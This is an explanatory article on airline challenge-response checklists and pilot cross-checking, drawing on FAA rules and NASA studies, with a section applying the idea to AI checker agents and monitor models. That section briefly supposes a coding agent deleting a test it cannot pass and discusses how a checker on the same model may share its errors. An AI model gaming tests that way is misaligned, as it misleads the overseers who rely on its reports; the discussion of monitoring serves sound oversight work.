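# Challenge-response checklists, two-person cross-checking, and checker agents in AI systems

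## Why one pilot reads and another answers

Shortly before an airliner lands, one pilot reads "Landing gear?" aloud from a card. The other pilot, who is flying the aircraft, looks at the gear lever and three small lights near it and answers, "Down, three green." The first pilot also checks the lever and lights before reading the next line. Airline pilot Patrick Smith gives this generic example in Ask the Pilot's *Checked, Set, Roger* (2015). He explains that the answer confirms both that somebody has moved the lever to "down" and that the lights show the wheels are down and locked. The next item is the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for slow flight. The answer, "thirty-five, thirty-five", confirms that the handle is at 35 degrees and that the gauge shows the flaps have reached that angle.

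In the method airlines call challenge-response, one pilot reads each checklist item and another answers, so a wrong setting has to get past two people before it can do harm. AI developers now use a similar method, where one program does a task and a second checks it. To tell whether the second program adds what a second pilot does, we need to understand both, and the cockpit is the older and better studied case.

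### Two ranks, two tasks

US regulations require an airline crew to have at least two pilots. Under § 121.385 of the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the airline must name one of them pilot in command and the other second in command, commonly called the captain and the first officer. Section 121.533, in the eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, gives the captain full control and authority during flight over the other crew members and their duties, "without limitation". In an emergency that leaves no time for consultation, the captain may depart from the airline's procedures and the regulations as far as safety requires.

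At every moment of a flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors, and either pilot can do either task. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), an advisory document from the US aviation regulator, defines the pilot flying as whoever controls the aircraft's path at the time. That pilot keeps the task even while the autopilot is steering, and should hand over control before turning to anything distracting. The monitoring pilot watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and steps in if necessary.

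*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a NASA study by Dismukes and Berman (2010), also lists the other pilot's actions among the things the monitoring pilot should watch. It reports that airlines used to call this person the "pilot not flying" and that many changed the title after the FAA issued guidance on monitoring in 2003. The law (§ 121.544) now requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

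Crews commonly swap the two tasks from one flight to the next. On the 60 airline flights that Berman watched from the cockpit, the captain flew 37 and the first officer 23. Dismukes and Berman thought the uneven split might be chance, though captains may also keep a flight when the weather is bad. The pilots' ranks stay the same when they swap tasks, so a captain may check a first officer's work in the morning, and that afternoon the first officer may check the work of someone who has legal authority over everything the first officer does.

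Rank also affects who reads the checklist. In the air, the monitoring pilot reads it, regardless of rank. On the ground, Smith writes, the first officer usually does. The FAA describes the same pattern for who calls for the checklist, which is usually the captain on the ground and the pilot flying in the air.

On older airliners, a flight engineer sat behind the pilots, within reach of most of the system controls, and read out a large part of the checklists. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, an early study for NASA, point out that the engineer was less occupied than the pilots with radio calls and taxiing, and could act as a kind of quality inspector. Newer aircraft have no flight engineer. Automation took over some of the engineer's duties and the two pilots took the rest, so the pilot who reads the list now usually has other work to do at the same time.

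### Normal and emergency checklists

A normal checklist is for routine flight. It is usually a card, sometimes laminated, with up to a dozen lists, one for each stage from preflight to shutdown. Smith says most lists have five or ten items and take a few seconds. The preflight list can run to thirty or more. Newer jets show the lists on a screen and carry a paper copy. The manufacturer writes the first version and each airline adapts it, so pilots at American and Delta read different words for the same Boeing 737 model.

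Pilots use a checklist to confirm work they should already have done. Before reading it, they set the switches and levers in a memorised sequence called a flow. After engine start, for example, the first officer on Smith's aircraft works from right to left, starting at the overhead panel, and among other things turns on fuel pumps and shuts off the small auxiliary engine that supplied power at the gate. If the pilots did everything right, they don't have to change any settings when they read the checklist.

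Airlines disagree about how many items a checklist should have. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that flew the Boeing 757 and found that one had 50 items to check between engine start and takeoff and the other had 13, not counting items peculiar to one company. The argument for a long list is that a checklist meant to confirm that the crew has set up the aircraft correctly should cover every setting. The argument against it is that pilots on short routes run their checklists three to ten times a day, and some cut a tedious list down to the items they consider deadly. One airline's list for the DC-9-50, a short- and medium-range jet, had 81 items before takeoff, and its pilots told the researchers they were worried about poor checklist discipline. Degani and Wiener doubted that the industry would ever agree on which items to include. The FAA's present guidance leans towards a short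 list, with a selection of the most critical items and others that show whether the crew did the flow correctly.

Trained crews read a checklist even when they have just set everything, partly because accidents are concentrated in a few phases of flight. Degani and Wiener cite a 1988 analysis in which the critical segments, such as takeoff, approach and landing, made up 27 per cent of average flight time but 76.3 per cent of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Normal checklists cluster just before those segments. Memory is also least reliable when a pilot is tired or ill, and the checklist is meant to produce the same result regardless.

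Emergency checklists, which pilots also call "non-normal" or "abnormal", work differently. They help a crew identify a malfunction and respond to it. A thick book, the Quick Reference Handbook, contains them for hundreds of situations, from a minor component failure to a landing on water. Smith calls these "do lists": the pilots touch nothing until the list calls for it. The exception is a handful of urgent steps, known as memory items, that pilots perform at once and check against the book when things have calmed down. Both pilots must take part in the most serious actions. Smith's example is shutting down an engine. If they shut down the wrong one, the aircraft could lose two engines instead of one.

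Degani and Wiener see frequency of use as the main difference between normal and emergency checklists. Crews rarely use the emergency checklist on passenger flights, and when they do, both pilots know that a mistake could turn a manageable fault into an accident. Pilots don't feel that way about a normal checklist they are reading for the fourth time that day. Familiarity is the particular weakness of the normal checklist, and the second pilot is there partly to compensate for it.

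### What the law requires

The rule behind these checklists, FAR 121.315 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, requires every airline to have an approved cockpit check procedure for each type of aircraft it flies. The procedure must include everything the crew needs to check for safety before engine start, takeoff and landing, and when an engine or another system fails in an emergency. It must be designed so that a crew member "will not need to rely upon his memory for items to be checked". Degani and Wiener quoted that phrase at the front of their 1990 study, and it was still in force in the eCFR in July 2026.

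The rule concerns the items to be checked, so it does not contradict the flow, which pilots perform from memory. A pilot may set the flaps from memory as long as a written list, rather than the same memory, prompts the crew to confirm them afterwards.

Section 121.315 does not require a second person to answer when a checklist is read. As Degani and Wiener noted, the rule does not specify a method and leaves almost everything to the airline and the FAA inspector who approves its procedures. The two-pilot minimum comes from § 121.385, which does not mention checklists. The idea that one pilot should read and the other should confirm and answer appears in the 2017 FAA guidance, which states that it is not mandatory. However, once an airline has written challenge-response into its approved procedure, the crew must follow it.

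The same regulations require much more separation between worker and checker in aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may not carry out the required inspection of their own work. The inspector works under a separate inspection unit, and only that unit's supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule the inspector. Pilots in a cockpit are not separated in this way. They sit side by side and often share the work they are checking, and one commands the other.

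### Agents that check agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and look at the results. It can work for many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent does this to write or repair programs.

Suppose a fault in an online shop charges some customers twice for one order. The shop's programmers ask a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the code, concludes that the payment page resends its request when the connection is slow, changes a few lines, runs the program's tests and writes a note saying the fault is gone. A second agent receives the programmers' request, the changed lines and the note, and approves the change. The shop then deploys the new code, perhaps without any person having read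 it.

The second agent in this story is a checker agent, which judges another agent's finished work and accepts or rejects it. A monitor model instead watches the first agent's actions during the work and raises an alarm if it detects a problem, such as the coding agent deleting a test it cannot pass. A monitoring pilot does both jobs, judging a finished set-up when the crew runs a checklist and watching the aircraft and the other pilot the rest of the time.

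### When a second checker helps

A checker, whether a pilot or a program, adds protection only if it checks independently, reports what it finds, and does not make mistakes in the same cases as the pilot or program it is checking.

Pilots have to look before they answer, which takes discipline because the right answer is nearly always the same. A pilot who has said "down, three green" on several hundred landings can say it again without looking. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000), an organisation that works to prevent air accidents, therefore advises the pilot who answers to check the item first, and the pilot who reads to verify the answer before going on. In the shop's case, a checker agent that approves a change because the doer reported in the note that the tests passed is relying on the doer's word. Rerunning the tests would at least give the checker its own evidence.

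A checker's observations are of no use until somebody else hears them. Dismukes and Berman distinguish lapses in monitoring, where a pilot fails to notice an error, from lapses in challenging, where a pilot notices the error but does not tell the colleague who made it. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. When the US National Transportation Safety Board studied crew-caused airline accidents in 1994, the reports it used lacked the detail to show how much each kind of lapse had contributed. The wording of an answer also matters. The FAA advises against replies such as "set" or "checked" because they give the other pilot less to confirm than the actual position of a switch does. The Flight Safety Foundation wants a pilot who cannot get the required setting to call out the actual setting. A checker agent that returns only "approved" likewise gives others little to confirm.

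A checker can look carefully and report honestly but still add nothing if it makes every mistake the doer made. This overlap is called error correlation, and two checkers who miss exactly the same faults catch no more than one would alone. The FAA warns that crew members sometimes see what they expect to see, and two pilots who learned the same procedures at the same airline may well expect the same thing. Two agents can have much more in common than that, since both may run on the same language model. If the coding agent wrongly blamed the slow connection for the double payments, a checker built on the same model may find that explanation just as convincing.

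## How the challenge-response procedure works

Degani and Wiener described how each step of the challenge-response procedure protects a crew and which shortcuts remove that protection. Wiener had told the public hearing on a 1987 airline crash that he knew of no human factors research on checklist design, and the pair found none when they searched US and Western European databases.

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours, from the observer's seat at one US airline that flew Boeing 737s and 757s. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were looking for. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven major airlines, and searched databases of accidents and of incidents that pilots had reported voluntarily. They write in their 1993 journal article, *Cockpit Checklists*, that they took no notes in flight and did not intend the study to provide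 statistical estimates. The study is therefore better evidence of how the procedure works and how it fails than of how often it fails.

### From the flow to the completion call

Before picking up the checklist card, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory in a sequence called a flow. Airlines teach the flow as a path across the panels, for example from top to bottom, so that the pilot's hand moves naturally from each control to the next. Degani and Wiener recommend that the checklist follow the same path, because a pilot who associates each item with a place on the panel is less likely to skip one.

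The captain (on the ground) or the pilot flying (in the air) then calls for the list by name, for example "Before taxi checklist". That pilot has to remember whether the crew finished the previous list and judge whether both pilots are free to attend to the next one. Many pilots use personal cues, such as the closing of the passenger doors for the before-start list. A busy pilot can miss the cue, and then nobody calls for the list. The FAA wants airlines to tie the call to a definite event instead, such as the aircraft reaching a point 2,000 feet before the line where it must stop short of the runway.

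In *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a report to the FAA that Degani co-wrote, Mauro, Barshi and colleagues (2016) prefer a long checklist before taxiing and a very short one before takeoff, because they want crews to run checklists when they can put everything else on hold. Crews can do this just after the ground crew has pushed the aircraft back and left, with the engines running and the parking brake on. Other aircraft may be queuing, but the pilots decide when to move. Pausing is much harder at the edge of the runway.

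After the captain calls for the checklist, the first officer reads out the first item as the challenge, ideally using the same words as the label on the switch or lever. In Degani and Wiener's account, both pilots then verify that the control is in the right position before the second pilot responds by stating its condition. Degani and Wiener thought "challenge-verification-response" would be a more accurate name for the method because the usual name leaves out this check. They also recommend touching the control to avoid looking away from it.

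Under the FAA's looser guidance, the pilot who answers must verify the item, but the pilot who reads may either verify it too or go on to the next. Both pilots should verify critical items. Before takeoff, these include the flaps, the speed brakes and the trim, which holds the nose at the right angle without constant pressure on the controls. Before landing, they include the landing gear and the flaps.

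After the last item, the pilot reading the checklist announces that it is complete. A paper card looks the same whether the crew has finished it or stopped halfway, so a distracted pilot may have no other reliable sign that the checklist was finished. Some airlines print the completion call as the last line of the list, some require it without printing it, and a few ignore it. Degani and Wiener want it printed, and so does the FAA, which warns that crews are more likely to omit something when it isn't.

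### Two kinds of redundancy

In engineering, redundancy means having a backup for something that may fail. Degani and Wiener identified two kinds in the checklist procedure. Configuration redundancy, which their 1993 article calls "set-up redundancy", comes from dealing with each item twice, first from memory in the flow and later when the list prompts a check. Mutual redundancy comes from two pilots supervising each other while they run the list.

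The flow and the later verification together provide configuration redundancy, even if only one pilot looks. Mutual redundancy requires both pilots to look during the verification. Reading and answering aloud provide neither unless somebody looks. If the pilot who answers does so from memory, the crew loses configuration redundancy because nobody has compared the setting with the list. The crew loses mutual redundancy when the pilot who reads never looks up from the card.

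The FAA's looser version is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for items outside the critical group. An airline that lets the reader go straight on to the next item is relying on one pilot to check each item. It still gets some of the benefit of a second person if the pilot who answers is not the one who set the control.

### Setting the flaps by two methods

The main alternative to challenge-response is the do-list, in which one pilot reads each item and the other carries it out and announces the result. Degani and Wiener call this "call-do-response". The crew has not already set the items from memory, so the list is their only prompt to do so.

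Suppose an aircraft needs its flaps at 15 degrees for takeoff. The first officer is about to move the lever when air traffic control calls on the radio. She answers, then goes on to the next task believing she has already set the flaps, when the lever is still at zero.

Suppose a crew using challenge-response reaches the checklist after the first officer has failed to set the flaps during the flow. The captain calls for the checklist a minute or two later, and the first officer reads "Flaps". The captain looks at the lever and the gauge, and both show zero, so he can't give the correct answer, which Mauro and colleagues recommend wording as "position fifteen, indicated fifteen". The first officer is looking at the same lever and may notice her mistake. The aircraft will take off with its flaps up only if the captain answers without looking properly and the first officer misses the error again,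 or if they both skip the line.

Degani and Wiener identify the weakness of the do-list method as the ease with which a skipped item can go unnoticed after an interruption. For example, the captain might read "Flaps" and a radio call might come before the first officer has moved the lever. When she has dealt with the call, the captain reads the next item. Both pilots think the flaps are done, and nothing later in the procedure sends them back to look. The do-list still has some mutual redundancy. If the first officer had moved the lever to 5 by mistake and announced "flaps five", the captain might well have corrected her. But when both pilots pass over an item, there is no action or announcement to correct.

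Airlines often mix challenge-response with the do-list. According to Degani and Wiener, these airlines mostly use challenge-response and keep the do-list for starting the engines, after takeoff and shutting the aircraft down. A crew can also accidentally turn a challenge-response checklist into a do-list by leaving items unset until somebody reads them out. To prevent this, the FAA advises airlines not to depend on a checklist to prompt any change in the aircraft's configuration. The crew should lower the landing gear at a fixed point, such as when the aircraft meets the radio beam that guides it down to the runway, then use the checklist to confirm that the gear is down.

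### Why emergency lists are mostly read-do

Crews use the do-list for emergencies such as an engine fire, even though it provides one less layer of protection, because configuration redundancy is only worth having if the first attempt, made from memory, is usually right. Pilots perform the normal flow on every flight but most emergency procedures only in training, so Mauro and colleagues conclude that in an emergency "nothing should be trusted to memory".

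The conditions are also worse. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) lists distraction, fatigue, too many simultaneous tasks, urgency and anxiety. The right action often depends on the result of the last one, so the checklist may give one set of steps if a light goes out and another if it stays on. Pilots can't sensibly carry out such a procedure from memory and check it at the end, particularly when some steps are irreversible. The exception is the memory items, which the FAA advises airlines to avoid where possible and to keep to fewer than three in any procedure.

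FAA Order 8900.1 gives US inspectors much the same guidance. Flight Safety Foundation explains that inspectors use the order when they approve an airline's checklists. *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief from the aviation safety consultancy PRISM, quotes the relevant passage. Inspectors should not accept the "do-verify" method, in which a flow is followed by a checklist, for emergency or other non-normal procedures unless the airline can provide "substantial evidence" that it works there. For emergencies the FAA expects "challenge-do-verify", in which a pilot reads an item, the crew carries it out, and they confirm it before going on.

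These names can mislead anyone comparing airlines or reading pilots' accounts. BCA (2018), a business aviation magazine, notes that many pilots say "challenge/response" when they mean the FAA's challenge-do-verify. Degani and Wiener use the same term to mean nearly the opposite.

An emergency can also reduce how much the pilots check each other. Mauro and colleagues think that under time pressure it may be better for one pilot to fly and talk to air traffic control while the other runs the checklist. The pilot flying can then attend fully to the aircraft's path, but checks the other pilot's handling of the fault less thoroughly.

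### What the answer contains, and how long the list is

The wording of the response affects how carefully the crew looks. Degani and Wiener quote a report from a pilot who was tired, late and rushed one night. The crew had left the previous landing speed in the autopilot window where the takeoff speed belonged. When they reached that checklist item, they looked and saw what seemed a normal arrangement, and the pilot answered "checked and set". They noticed the error during the takeoff run. The pilot suggested reading out the number instead, which takes no longer to say.

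A pilot is less able to answer without looking when the response must be a number, but this does not guarantee a correct answer. A pilot who expects to see fifteen can say "fifteen" even when the lever is at a different setting.

The length of the list depends partly on how much an airline trusts its aircraft's computers. For the Boeing 757, one airline listed 13 items and another listed 50. The aircraft's alerting system reports some wrong settings by itself, and Boeing's policy was to leave those items off the checklist. Some airlines put them back because computers fail too. Route length also matters. The long-haul pilots interviewed ran their lists only once or twice a day and objected less to long ones. Mauro and colleagues suggest that an airline might reasonably use short lists for short routes and longer lists for long ones.

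The order of the items also matters, because the longer the reading takes, the more likely an interruption becomes. Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items first, even if the crew then cannot check the panels in the order they are laid out. They also recommend listing a very few items twice. Pilots call these "killer items" because omitting one could by itself cause an accident. The flaps are one example, and a late runway change may require a new flap setting after the crew has checked the old one.

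By 2016 Degani had co-written a paper that was more doubtful about repetition. In it, Mauro and colleagues argue that a pilot who already believes the flaps are set will probably still believe it when asked a second time. They prefer to add a different kind of check, such as briefly advancing the thrust levers, which should sound a warning horn if the flaps are up. The horn can also fail. Their objection seems right for memory slips, but repetition is easier to justify when the required setting has changed, because the pilots then have a reason to look again.

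Most of these rules rest on observation and reasoning, and few have had their effects measured. Mauro and colleagues report that in one carefully evaluated case, new procedures designed by their method cut the errors observers saw airline pilots make by 84 per cent. That figure is for the redesign of whole procedures, so it doesn't measure the contribution of any single checklist rule.

### Keeping the place

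A paper checklist has no pointer to the current item, so unless the pilot marks the card, the crew must remember where they stopped. The psychologist Donald Broadbent told Degani and Wiener that any other activity during the sequence can easily displace this memory. Some pilots slide a thumb down the card as they read, though the lines are often too close together for a thumb to mark just one. Others tick off items with a grease pencil, which is awkward in the dark. Several airlines require the pilot to call "hold" and name the item when interrupted, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did so.

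The FAA recommends that a crew unsure of its place restart the relevant section. Degani and Wiener thought requiring a restart was reasonable only for fairly short lists, which is another argument for keeping lists short.

Some lists let the crew mark each finished item. At the time of the 1990 study, one major US airline had a small panel for its takeoff and landing lists on which the pilot covered each item with a slide or switched off a light behind it. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants. The estimated chance of error per item is about 1 in 100 for a list with no means of checking items off, and about 3 in 1,000 for a list that has one.

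The difference adds up over a whole list. If every item had the same independent risk of being missed, a crew reading 13 items without check-off would miss at least one on about 12 per cent of readings. With 50 items, the figure would be about 40 per cent. Check-off would reduce these to about 4 and 14 per cent. These figures are only a guide because the underlying estimates come from power-plant work and the risk per item may rise as a list gets longer. Still, a 1980 experiment by Rouse and Rouse also supports check-off. People made fewer errors and worked faster with a computer screen that dimmed each completed item than with a paper checklist. Later electronic checklists can also detect the state of some aircraft systems directly.

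With configuration redundancy, missing a line on a checklist usually does no harm, because the pilot has already set the item in the flow. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots forget a given item in 1 flow out of 100 and miss its line in 1 checklist out of 100. If the two lapses were independent, both would happen on the same flight once in 10,000 flights. With a do-list, a missed line leaves the item unset, so the rate would stay at 1 in 100. In a real cockpit, the two lapses are likely to share causes, since a crew that rushed the flow because it was late will probably rush the checklist too. The true benefit is therefore smaller than this calculation suggests.

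### After the flight engineer left

The challenge-response method developed in cockpits that often had a flight engineer to do the challenging, and some procedures that suited three people worked less well with two. Degani and Wiener describe an airline that did not allow its crews to call the landing checklist complete until the flaps were fully down. On some approaches, that happened only about 500 feet above the height at which the crew had to decide whether to land. The procedure had worked satisfactorily when an engineer shared the list, but with only two pilots it took attention from both of them at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

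Newer cockpits also made it harder for one pilot to see what the other was doing. An engineer's panel showed the state of many systems at a glance, whereas a pilot in a newer aircraft might have to call up the right page on a screen. When Wiener surveyed 166 Boeing 757 pilots, the captains tended to think the aircraft had not made it any easier to supervise a first officer.

Several airlines responded by letting the monitoring pilot both read and answer the checklist during some parts of the flight, which removes mutual redundancy entirely. At Republic Airlines, the monitoring pilot ran the climb checklist alone, including the step of switching on the centre fuel tank's pumps. On an MD-82 flight in 1983, the captain asked for the list earlier than usual, during a turn. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, planned to stop partway through and wait for the order to retract the flaps.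 That order and a radio call interrupted him, and he later wrote that he might have left the pumps off. At 35,000 feet both engines stopped, with the wing tanks empty and all the fuel the flight needed in the centre tank. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet and landed safely in Las Vegas.

The crew relied on the list to remind them to turn the pumps on, and only one pilot was running it, so the flight had neither kind of redundancy for that item. The FAA's 2017 guidance still says that the after-takeoff and after-landing lists may be exceptions to the rule that one pilot reads and another confirms. One reason it gives for leaving the second pilot out of some checks is that the pilot flying should not divert attention from the aircraft's path to an item someone else can handle.

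## How often the check fails on ordinary flights

The Republic crew had no second check on its fuel pumps because the airline's procedure did not include one. Most procedures do, but crews sometimes skip the check or go through it without looking. To find out how often, Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 routine airline flights between 2005 and 2008. He recorded 899 departures from procedure, of which 18 per cent were corrected.

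### What Berman saw from the jump seat

Berman, an airline pilot, observed flights at three airlines, two of them American, on six types of aircraft. Only two of the flights were at one of the airlines. Before each flight he studied the airline's manual, and during the flight he noted every difference from it that he could see, however small. Dismukes and Berman call these differences "deviations" because some of them were not errors. For example, a pilot who is listening to an air traffic controller may be right to delay a routine altitude call.

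Of the 899 deviations, 314 were in what Dismukes and Berman call primary procedures, the work of operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems, programming the autopilot and planning for bad weather. Another 194 were in the use of checklists. The other 391 were in monitoring, where a pilot, for example, missed a required call or did not verify a colleague's entry. The average flight had 15 deviations, with a range of one to 38.

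Dismukes and Berman call a deviation "trapped" when somebody catches and corrects it. In primary procedures, 35 per cent of deviations were trapped, compared with 14 per cent in checklist use and 6 per cent in monitoring. Pilots or others corrected 14 of 18 errors on the autopilot control panel and 32 of 62 wrongly set systems, but only 1 of the 113 cases in which a pilot left out a required verification.

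The 35 per cent figure is the best guide to how well crews catch mistakes in the work itself, because the two lower figures are for lapses in checking, which are harder to notice. A wrongly set switch stays in the wrong position, where a colleague can find it. But if a pilot fails to look at a switch that happens to be right, nothing is out of place afterwards, and a colleague could notice the lapse only by watching the pilot's eyes at the time. A crew can therefore lose a layer of protection without either pilot knowing.

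Of the 161 corrections, 17 per cent came from the pilot who had deviated, who noticed the problem alone. The other pilot made 63 per cent, and so corrected about 11 per cent of all the deviations. Captains did better at this than first officers when they were monitoring. Air traffic controllers made 17 corrections, and Berman, who was obliged to speak up about serious hazards, made 11.

Crews probably noticed more deviations than they corrected. Berman, observing from the jump seat, could not tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's deviation or had seen it and said nothing. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots who did not challenge an error most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to need action.

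Berman was also the only observer, so there is no way to tell whether someone else would have recorded the same things. He found more checklist and procedural deviations on the aircraft he knew best, and he was occupied with his notes at busy moments. He judged whether pilots were looking at a control by the direction of their heads, which is only a rough guide. Dismukes and Berman therefore do not compare the airlines, and they advise caution in comparing how common each type of deviation was.

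### Six ways to weaken a checklist

Dismukes and Berman sorted the 194 checklist deviations into six types.

| What the crew did | Times seen | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used the checklist as a do-list instead of doing the flow first | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking, or without looking properly | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
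| Ran the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the checklist | 13 | 10 |

A crew that skips the flow loses the second check of the aircraft's configuration and may also miss items in the flow that aren't on the checklist. At one airline, the monitoring pilot was supposed to prepare for arrival by turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressure and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist then repeated only the first two tasks, so a pilot who went straight to it never scanned the instruments. Most of the crews Berman watched ran this checklist as a do-list, and Dismukes and Berman suggest that the official procedure may not work well in practice. Another checklist repeated almost everything in the flow, and pilots may have seen little point in doing both.

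When the pilot who answers doesn't look, only the reader can catch a wrong setting. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article about the same flights, describes a first officer who read "Doors?" and a captain who answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Some of the crews that Degani and Wiener had watched two decades earlier would have been less likely to catch it, because the reader never looked up from the card and so provided no second check.

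Degani and Wiener also saw pilots call several items in one batch and get all the answers together. This is quicker, but it weakens both kinds of redundancy, because both pilots have to remember which items they have covered and neither has time to look at each control as its turn comes.

Some checks were incomplete partly because of how the list was written. The item "hydraulics" required a pilot to look at the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front, then give the single answer "Set and checked". Some pilots looked only at the switches but gave the same answer, and Berman and Dismukes suspect that many of them didn't know they had left anything out.

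A checklist can also interfere with other checks. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside.

Pilots did best at catching checklists that nobody had called for, which are much easier to notice than a pilot's failure to glance at something. In 10 of the 13 cases, the other pilot suggested running the list.

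### Why a trained pilot answers without checking

Dismukes and Berman use what psychologists know about memory and attention to explain these lapses. They did not discuss the deviations with the crews, and they call their explanations somewhat speculative, though plausible.

A pilot who set a switch a minute ago may answer the checklist from memory instead of looking at the switch again. Airlines' written procedures often don't make clear whether the pilot has to look. Pilots can answer some items only from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is out of the way. A pilot who wrongly remembers setting a switch will answer just as confidently, so the checklist no longer serves as a second check on how the aircraft was set up.

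Degani and Wiener often saw the pilot flying give the expected answer immediately after the challenge, particularly on the approach to landing, when there was a lot else to do. Several pilots with this habit compensated by giving all the answers first and then looking over the panel to check them. This restores the missing check only if there is time for it and nobody interrupts.

The pilot's memory may also come from a different flight. A pilot on the fourth flight of the day has already set the flaps for takeoff three times, and can vividly remember doing so without being able to tell which flight it was. Psychologists call this source memory confusion. Barshi (2021), a NASA research psychologist, adds in the column *Insight* that tired pilots confuse flights more easily.

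In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes searched 1,299 airline incident reports submitted to NASA's voluntary reporting system in 2001 and found 75 in which pilots reported memory failures. In all but one, the pilot had forgotten to do something rather than forgotten a fact. Thirteen of the reports were about crews that landed without clearance, nearly always because they had not switched their radio to the control tower's frequency. Pilots have almost always received clearance by late in an approach, and Nowinski and colleagues think pilots can confuse the present approach with memories of earlier ones. Two pilots who have flown together all day share many of those memories, so this confusion may weaken mutual redundancy as well as configuration redundancy.

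Pilots can also look at a control and see the setting they expect. Berman watched a captain look at the switch for the air supply from the auxiliary engine and answer "On" when it was off. Dismukes and Berman note that the eyes must rest on an item for about 300 milliseconds to take in enough information, and a hurried glance may be shorter. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had seen a wrong setting as the right one. For example, a pilot might look at a flap handle set to zero and call "flaps five" because the handle was always at five by that stage.

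This can happen to two people in succession. In a report that Degani and Wiener quote, a valve between two hydraulic systems was open when it should have been closed. The flight engineer answered the checklist item with "close", and the captain then told the ground crew that the valve was closed and that one of the systems had no pressure. It did have pressure, which reached the nose-wheel steering and broke the tow bar as the aircraft left the gate. The person who reported it could offer only one explanation, that crews look at this valve and gauge before every departure and come to expect them to be right. Both kinds of redundancy failed even though, by this account, the crew did look.

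Barshi writes that NASA has used eye-tracking equipment to record where pilots look in flight. The researchers found that pilots sometimes don't look at all, and sometimes look but see what they expect to see. He doesn't say how often either happens, but eye-tracking avoids Berman's problem of having to guess where pilots are looking from the position of their heads.

With enough repetition, a pilot can answer the challenge automatically, without looking at the panel or remembering having set it. Some of Degani and Wiener's pilots called this "sing-song". Barshi sees a conflict between expertise, which makes routine actions fast and effortless, and the checklist, which requires experts to do a routine action slowly and with full attention.

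Some crews take this habit further and run the whole list from memory. Degani and Wiener saw pilots at night take out the card but leave the light off. Others touched the card without taking it out of its slot. One flight engineer ran every checklist of a trip with his card stuck in a crack at the edge of his panel. The federal rule is meant to prevent this reliance on memory. If the answers are automatic too, the crew loses both configuration redundancy and mutual redundancy, and is protected only by the original flow.

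Careful checking also fades with time because skipping it rarely has consequences. Degani and Wiener compare it to wearing a seat belt, which drivers know is important but which rarely makes a difference on any one trip. Pilots feel the bounce when they handle a landing badly, but they get no such feedback when they say "three green" without looking at the lights, because the lights are almost always green. Dismukes and Berman think many pilots don't realise that their habits have slipped. The crew can lose either kind of redundancy this way, depending on which pilot stops looking.

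Dismukes and Berman suggest that instructors privately ask one pilot to make a deliberate error during simulator training, to see whether the other pilot catches it. They also recommend pointing at each overhead switch while naming it, as Berman saw a first officer do. Pointing drew both pilots' eyes to the switch and slowed them down a little.

One of the flights was on a Boeing 737 that required the first officer to put the pressurisation system into flight mode after starting the engines. Most of the airline's 737s did not need this step. The first officer left it out, perhaps from habit, and the pilots then missed the wrong setting on two successive checklists that covered it. If the first officer's step and the two checklists each failed independently once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million. Even with dozens of items to check on every flight, it would be surprising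 to see this within 60 flights. One case can't prove much, but this one is consistent with the same expectation misleading the crew each time.

### Putting 15 deviations a flight in proportion

Fifteen deviations is a small number compared with the chances to deviate. At one airline, a flight involved 10 checklists with a total of 197 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the rate of error per opportunity was "probably well under one percent". But the average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, which is 1.6 per cent of 197, so the rate falls below 1 per cent only if each challenge or response counts as more than one opportunity. Counting this way seems fair, since a pilot can get each one wrong by using the wrong words, failing to look or failing to answer, but it makes the estimate rough.

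The rate was much higher for some tasks. The three airlines required the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its level-off altitude. Pilots missed this call or made it late 137 times, about a third of the time by Dismukes and Berman's estimate. A chime sounds at the same point, and pilots had come to rely on it. This is usually harmless, but the call is meant for cases where a pilot has set the automation wrongly, and in those cases the chime may not sound.

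The deviations were also unevenly spread. Berman saw no more than two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews that deviated more before takeoff tended to deviate more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so some of the variation probably came from the crews' own habits. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Flights running late did not have significantly more deviations.

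Dismukes and Berman examined 31 of the flights in detail to see what harm the deviations did. Of 518 deviations, 89 per cent had no visible effect and about 2 per cent led to further errors. The other 44, or 8.5 per cent, left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to notice and correct, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system wrongly set. Although that percentage is low, it amounts to an average of more than one per flight. A deviation with no visible effect may also have removed a safeguard that the crew did not need that day.

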